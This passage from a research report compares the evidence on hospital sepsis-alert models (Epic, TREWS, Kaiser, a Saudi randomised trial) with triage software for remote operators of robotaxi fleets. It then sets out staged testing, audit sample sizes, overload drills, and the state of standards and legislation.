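| All, up to discharge | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 47% | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so most of the alerts that looked like successes gave them no new information.

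More than half of the drop in the Epic model's figure between the second and third rows may come from having to predict sooner, with less data. Kamran's team built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its figure still fell 9 points, from 60% to 51%, compared with 15 points for Epic's model. The drop therefore doesn't show that Epic's model had learned only doctors' suspicions.

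Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published findings of positive effects on patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Software that ranks robots could easily have the same flaw. If a company trains an urgency score on its own logs, and the inputs include whether an operator has opened the car's live video, the score will look excellent in tests because it will be high for the cars that operators were already worried about.

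### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built with a different method and adjustable to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems.

The new version is clearly better than the old one. It ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's range was still 80% to 90%. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%.

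Even the 60% overstates the model's performance. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour until a blood count comes back, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These excluded cases, which resemble a robot fleet's silent failures, were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of the cases there.

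The positive predictive value also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, a June 2026 study of the revised model, found that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis but only about 4% of individual alerts were right. A patient whose score stays high all day counts once in the first figure and many times in the second. Wong and colleagues similarly found 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for 8 hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still wrong.

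As of August 2025, health organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Alert fatigue

Hospitals use the term *alert fatigue* when staff see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop responding to them. False alarms caused a similar loss of compliance in the laboratory.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this as much to the burden on staff as to the model. Escobar cites a hospital that automated a simpler score, the original NEWS. Nurses there also largely ignored the alerts, and neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care changed.

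Staff responded very differently to TREWS, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, and for 53% within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. TREWS raised about 7 alerts per 100 hospital visits, while the original Epic model had flagged 18 of every 100 stays at Michigan. The TREWS rate was lower partly because its developers had listened to clinicians and made this version wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting. Waiting presumably gives doctors less warning time, but it also gives them a specific sign to check.

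The two systems also differed in training data and in how much support the hospitals gave, so the comparison can't show that fewer alerts made people respond.

### Do the alerts save lives?

The 2022 study of TREWS followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within 3 hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (about 19% in relative terms) than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

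The October commentary calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the ward is quiet or the symptoms are clear, and either could improve a patient's chances by itself. The study also compared only fast and slow responses, so it didn't test whether having alerts is better than having none. It gives good reason to think a quick response matters but can't prove that the system saved lives.

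Kaiser Permanente's system puts a person between the software and the ward:

1. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert at 8%.
2. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, reviews the patient's records.
3. If the alert looks justified, the remote nurse calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.
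4. The remote nurse then checks that the hospital staff follow through.

The rapid-response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients. Ward staff don't see the scores. Kaiser displayed them in a pilot at two hospitals but removed them from the dashboards when it expanded the programme, according to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*.

The system went live at 19 more hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019, one or a few at a time. Escobar compared 15,487 stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold after the system went live with 28,462 in which a patient would have reached it had the system been running. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). Escobar's team estimated that the system prevented 520 deaths a year.

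This is stronger evidence than the TREWS study because it compares outcomes with and without the system. But only the first three hospitals got the system in random order, and Kaiser chose the order of the rest for practical reasons. The researchers also found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and they couldn't rule out a general improvement in the hospitals' culture. Mortality barely changed among patients who never reached the threshold, which is weak evidence against that explanation because a general improvement would probably have helped them too.

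The best causal evidence comes from a trial in Saudi Arabia. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) randomised the order in which 45 wards at five hospitals switched on a sepsis alert. Five more wards switched it on every two months, and in the wards still waiting, the software recorded alerts without showing them to anyone. Because the order was random, better staff or healthier patients should not explain a difference between the groups.

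The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to NEJM Journal Watch, clinicians had training in how to respond, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge and document each alert. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts on.

The drawbacks reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* were more kidney replacement therapy, more infections with *C. difficile* (a gut infection that often follows antibiotics) and more emergency resuscitation calls. The paper also mentions possible contamination, meaning that staff in wards still waiting for the alert may have picked up the new habits, which would normally make the measured benefit too small. The trial tested the alert, the training and the duty to respond as a package,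 so it can't show how much each contributed.

An earlier, much smaller randomised trial, which Escobar discusses, had a less encouraging result. Alerts sent to a rapid-response team shortened hospital stays but didn't change the number of deaths.

### Which lessons carry over to robots?

**The need to validate an aid where it will be used** is the lesson with the firmest support. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have worked badly. All four health systems had adjusted the revised model to their own patients beforehand, yet its positive predictive value still varied twofold. A robot company should therefore expect an urgency score to perform differently in each city, even after local tuning.

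Robot companies will find this harder than hospitals do. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months of testing. A company whose fleet has one truly urgent request a week would need about 26 years to collect as many cases. It would have to accept a much rougher estimate or pool data from its cities, which would hide the differences between cities that it is looking for.

**Workload depends on alerts per person.** Kaiser chose a threshold that gives one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A positive predictive value can't show whether a workload is bearable. The triage aid in the earlier example raised 59 flags per 1,000 requests, about 50 of them false. An operator who handles 1,000 requests over twenty shifts gets about three flags a shift and can easily check them all. An operator who handles them in a single 8-hour shift gets a flag about every 8 minutes.

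None of the hospital studies varied the number of alerts alone, so they don't show where the limit on alerts is. Any count of the alert workload should also include everyone who has to look at an alert. Kaiser's ward staff have few interruptions because remote nurses screen the alerts, but Kaiser still has to pay for that screening. Escobar notes that Kaiser spreads the cost over 21 hospitals and that many other hospitals may not be able to afford it.

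**Evaluations should measure outcomes as well as accuracy**, because accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to benefit. Kaiser's model catches only 49% of deteriorating patients, and the Saudi rule looks at three signs, yet mortality was lower with both. The revised Epic model ranks patients well, but Wong's study wasn't designed to measure whether patients do better with it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts looked at anything beyond accuracy.

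Many of the studies that do look at outcomes are weak. A rapid review for the US health research agency AHRQ found 36 studies that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced a sepsis alert, without a separate comparison group. A robot company that tested its triage aid this way could not separate the aid's effect from the effect of improvements to its driving software over the same months.

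Deaths and injuries are too rare in a robot fleet to be the main measure. The two measures behind the safe ratio, correct answers and short waits for urgent requests, would be more practical. The company should also track side effects, as the Saudi researchers did. For example, an aid that makes operators stop more cars might prevent a collision but also cause a stopped car to block a fire engine.

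**Giving someone the duty to respond is probably necessary but not enough.** In all the favourable studies, a particular person had to evaluate each alert. NEWS2 builds in this duty by setting a response deadline and a required level of skill for every total score. But no study tested the same alert with and without the duty, and the small trial with a rapid-response team found no effect on deaths.

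Kaiser's remote screening would suit only the slower problems in robot supervision. Its alerts arrive up to 12 hours ahead, so a few minutes of review do no harm, but adding another person to review an alert would be a serious mistake when a car is on a level crossing. Screening might work well for warnings such as those from Avride's watcher, many of which probably concern a robot that is doing fine.

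### How patients differ from robots

In hospitals, software or a nurse scores every patient on the ward, including those who feel well and haven't asked for help. A triage aid for robots usually ranks only the robots that have sent a request. A fleet could instead score every robot every minute, which would bring the same benefits and false alarms as Avride's snapshots.

Doctors also disagree about who had sepsis and when it began. Wong and colleagues counted only patients who eventually received antibiotics and a test for infection, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would count as not having it. Robot companies have better evidence, because a collision or a blocked ambulance leaves timestamped video that reviewers can rewatch. Reviewers would still disagree about near misses. As in hospitals, if an operator steps in early and nothing bad happens, the records may look exactly like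 those of a false alarm.

The most useful difference between robot fleets and hospitals is that software can stop many robots while a person works out what is wrong, whereas a hospital can't pause a patient's illness. When stopping is safe, a fleet can use a more sensitive alarm than a hospital can, because a false alarm delays the robot by only a few minutes. But stopping also causes problems, mostly for other people, such as passengers on a tram stuck behind a stopped robotaxi.

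## How can an aid be tested before operators are given more robots?

A company can introduce a triage aid in steps, so that the software's first mistakes can't hurt anyone. It should increase the number of robots per operator last. If it gives operators more robots on the day it introduces the aid and urgent requests start to wait longer, it can't tell whether the software or the extra robots caused the delay.

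| Step | What the aid does | What to measure | What should stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Processes recorded requests | Urgent requests ranked low or wrongly closed, by type and city | More such errors than under the current method |
| Silent running | Processes live requests, but operators don't see the output | The same errors, plus crashes, slow replies and stale data | Clearly worse results than in replay |
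| Advice | Ranks, summarises or proposes, and operators decide | Urgent requests answered correctly and in time; wrong proposals accepted | Operators do worse on urgent requests than without the aid |
| Settling | Closes requests in a few narrow classes | Wrong closures found by audit | One serious wrong closure, or an error rate above the limit |
| Higher ratio | The same work, with more robots per operator | Waits and errors on urgent requests, including during overload | Results below the standard for urgent requests |

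### From recordings to live advice

Each recording in a replay test should end at the moment the request arrived. Otherwise the aid could pick up clues from what the operator did next, much as a sepsis model can from doctors' orders. The requests should also be newer than those the company used to train the aid.

Some companies may not keep the necessary data. May Mobility wrote in its reply to Senator Markey that it records operators' screens but that, after a session ends, it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to the operator. A screen recording contains only what the operator chose to look at, so it may lack data that a new aid would have used.

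Replay also can't show what would have happened if the operator had answered differently. If the operator sent a car around a lorry but the aid would have told it to wait, reviewers have to simulate or guess the outcome of waiting.

Running the aid silently, with its output hidden from operators, adds live data and real network problems to the test. The Saudi hospitals did this when their software recorded sepsis alerts that ward staff couldn't yet see. With robots, though, the hidden aid might flag a person under a car whom no operator has noticed. Withholding that warning to keep the experiment cleaner would be indefensible, so a separate reviewer should see the most serious flags and pass them on to the operators.

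When the aid and the operator disagree, reviewers should judge the two answers without knowing which came from the aid. The rate of agreement is a poor measure by itself because the operator can be wrong, as happened with the school bus in Austin, and an aid that agreed would have made the same mistake.

Once operators can see the advice, the company needs to compare their work with and without it. It can show summaries and proposals for a random half of requests. This doesn't work for ranking, because moving one request up the queue moves others down. The company would have to turn ranking on or off for whole shifts, chosen at random.

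### Auditing requests that nobody opened

Robotaxi companies already audit their operators. Tesla reviews random help requests and takes operators off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge. Software that closes requests needs such audits even more, since no operator is there to notice its mistakes.

The company should draw a random sample of the requests the software closed. For each one, a reviewer watches video from before the closure and the few minutes after it, then decides whether the robot still needed a person. Some companies would have to record more to do this. Interiano wrote that Aurora starts recording a session when an operator opens the assistance tool, so a request that software closed before then would leave no session to review.

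Testers should draw a separate sample of the requests that the aid ranked low. Reviewers should rate the urgency of each request from the information available when it arrived, without seeing the aid's score or the outcome. For example, a request from a car stopped on tram tracks was urgent even if the car waited ten minutes and no tram came.

Finding no serious errors in a larger sample supports a stronger claim about the error rate. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly sampled closures is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, it is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To show that fewer than 1 closure in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a company therefore needs to review about 3,000 closures and find no serious errors. At two minutes each, the review takes 100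 hours.

If the sample contains one serious error, the company needs about 4,700 samples to show the same thing. But it should fix the sample size in advance. If it planned for 3,000 samples but would extend the sample to 4,700 if it found one error, software with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%. If reviewers catch only 80% of serious errors, the company needs 3,750 clean samples instead of 3,000.

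Software that passes such an audit could still make almost five serious errors a day if it closes 5,000 requests a day with an error rate just under 1 in 1,000. For requests where a wrong answer could injure someone, only about two extra errors in a million would be acceptable by the earlier cost comparison. Showing a rate that low would take 1.5 million samples without an error, or 50,000 hours of reviewing, so people should keep handling those requests.

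An audit also covers only the software version that was running at the time. Waymo says it checks in every release cycle that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions. A triage aid needs a new check at least as often, and replaying a fixed set of difficult requests would be a quick way to start.

### Finding the rare emergencies

Random samples contain very few emergencies. Suppose 1 in every 10,000 requests that the software closed was actually an emergency. A random sample of 3,000 closed requests would contain no emergencies about 74% of the time. In those cases, the audit would find no mistakes of this kind, even if the software had closed every emergency in the fleet.

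Auditors should therefore also check the closures where trouble is most likely. They could review every closure that was soon followed by a second request from the same robot, a rider's complaint or a call from the police, and take extra samples near schools, hospitals and railway lines. If 2% of closures involve a school bus, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them. Finding no errors in those 60 would show only that the error rate for school buses is below about 5%. The company should report the targeted samples separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the estimate of the overall error rate.

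A *seeded test case* is a request with a known right answer that the company slips into the queue. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. For a robot fleet, the case could be a recording of a real or staged emergency with no vehicle connected, so a wrong answer does no harm. It tests whether the aid ranks the request high enough and whether an operator opens it in time and answers correctly. Some cases should include a wrong proposal, to test whether operators check the aid's proposals.

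If the aid and the operators handle 300 seeded emergencies without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that their failure rate on emergencies of that kind is below about 1%. But the company can only seed emergencies it has recorded or thought of, and operators may learn to recognise the fakes. Seeded cases also distract operators from real robots, so the software should hold them back while a real urgent request is waiting.

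Silent failures produce no request, so seeding requests can't test whether operators notice them. The company could instead block all messages from a parked robot and time how long it takes someone to notice.

### Tests under overload

A company can use a simulator, with its usual number of operators on duty, to test whether an aid still works when many problems occur at once. Good results on ordinary shifts don't show that it will.

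One drill should simulate hundreds of robots failing from a single cause, as in the San Francisco blackout, along with a few unrelated emergencies. The main measure is how long those emergencies go unanswered, because software that groups similar requests could make it hard to notice a car that is blocking a fire engine. The drill should also include the people who would lead the response. Waymo told the California regulator that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, so a drill could time how quickly they step in.

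Another test should cover the loss of an operations centre. Suppose 70 operators serve 3,000 cars, spend 30 seconds on each request and are busy 60% of the time. They answer 84 requests a minute. If the loss removes half of them, the other 35 can answer at most 70 a minute. If cars stand still and send nothing new while they wait, the backlog grows until about 500 cars are stuck.

Losing all the operators with a particular skill can do more damage than losing a larger number of other operators. Waymo's whole collision team works in the United States, so an outage at both of its American centres would leave nobody certified to handle collisions, however many operators were on duty in the Philippines. A drill should therefore remove the operators with the scarcest skills.

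The aid can also fail, and this may be the most important case to test because the company has set its staffing assuming the aid works. In the earlier example, an operator needed 18 seconds per request with proposals and 40 without. If operators are busy half the time with the aid, losing it would give them 11% more work than they could handle. If the software also settles 80% of requests, an outage would send operators five times as many. The company can test this by switching the aid off for a few planned shifts with extra operators standing by, which also keeps everyone in practice at working without it.

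When operators are overloaded, Zoox brings in staff, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Moving sessions could take effect within seconds if the other centre has spare staff. Reducing the fleet is slower, since a taxi with a rider has to finish its trip, and cars returning to the depot may still need help on the way.

Zoox didn't tell the senator what level of use triggers these measures. That level has to be low enough to give the measures time to work. During the blackout, Waymo suspended its rides almost an hour after requests surged, when many cars were already stuck. A drill should measure the time from the trigger until operators are again answering urgent requests within the standard.

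### Raising the ratio

A company that has passed these tests can give its operators more robots in small steps, such as from 20 to 22 each, without releasing new driving software at the same time. Each step should last long enough to include bad weather, school days and at least one large public event. The company should decide in advance which results would require going back to fewer robots per operator, and give the supervisor on duty the authority to make that change.

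Lowering the ratio of robots to operators also requires enough operators. If the company lets operators go as soon as the ratio rises, it can reverse the change only by taking robots off the road. Keeping the old number of operators available for the first few months would be sensible.

### What standards and audits cover

Standards bodies and regulators have concentrated on operators and vehicles. The public descriptions of their standards, audits and proposals include no test of the triage software.

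AVSC's 2023 practice for remote assistance describes what triggers a request and limits operators to giving advice. According to Interiano, it also gives guidance on training and on responding to triggers. Aurora says it led the work on the practice's definitions, so the industry is partly checking itself against its own standard. A second practice, AVSC (2026), covers how companies train, qualify and assess operators, and the human factors that affect their performance. International terminology is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing in a UN regulation.

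Waymo (2025) reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme against AVSC's 2023 practice. The auditors reviewed training and how Waymo carries out its policies, and spent several days watching operations at a site. In its letter to the senator, Waymo adds that the audit included cybersecurity and checked that the work was remote assistance, not remote driving. Neither account covers how the software ranks or closes requests.

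Waymo announced the result in November 2025, a month before the blackout overwhelmed its operators. The audit may still be right, because a company can train its operators exactly as the practice recommends and have too few of them when many robots need help at once.

### California's rules

California comes closer to regulating triage. New state rules require a company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many operators it needs (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). According to the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must also describe what triggers a request, its response times and how it tests its incident plans, for example with simulations or dry runs. But a company could describe its ranking rule accurately even if the rule works badly.

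The state has stricter rules for responding to emergency officials. Under a law that took effect on 1 July 2026, whose text FindLaw publishes, companies with driverless cars on the road must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials at the scene must be able to reach a person just as quickly through a device in the car. If an official orders an area cleared, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. To renew its permit, a company must certify that it complies with the 30-second rules.

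A city can check the 30-second limit by calling. But the limit doesn't apply to requests from cars or riders, and a company could meet it by moving operators from the cars' queue to the phones. An overload test should measure the waits in both queues at the same time.

### Federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require manufacturers to prepare a *safety case*, a documented argument that their driving system is acceptably safe. The required contents include sensors, hazard analysis and crash response, but not remote assistance. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill in February. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected to the draft because companies wouldn't have to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities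 Dive.

Other proposals deal with results on the road. A bill that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January would make companies report unplanned stoppages, so outsiders could at least see how often cars get stuck. In March, his office said he was preparing another bill covering operators' location and qualifications, network delays and reporting. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a July proposal for national standards to keep driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. The road safety regulator NHTSA also plans tests of how vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

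Two bills could directly limit the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let a city agency set the ratio (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). The federal BUILD America 250 Act, which covers commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses, would set up a committee to recommend how many vehicles a remote person "may be responsible for without reducing the level of public safety" (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite that article's title, only a House committee had approved the bill when the article was written in June.

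A fixed legal limit would be easy to enforce, but it would be the same for a fleet with a well-tested aid as for a fleet with none. Tying the limit to public safety is more sensible and would bring it close to a safe ratio. To recommend such a limit, the committee would need test results from the companies, but Waymo told the senator that even operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential.
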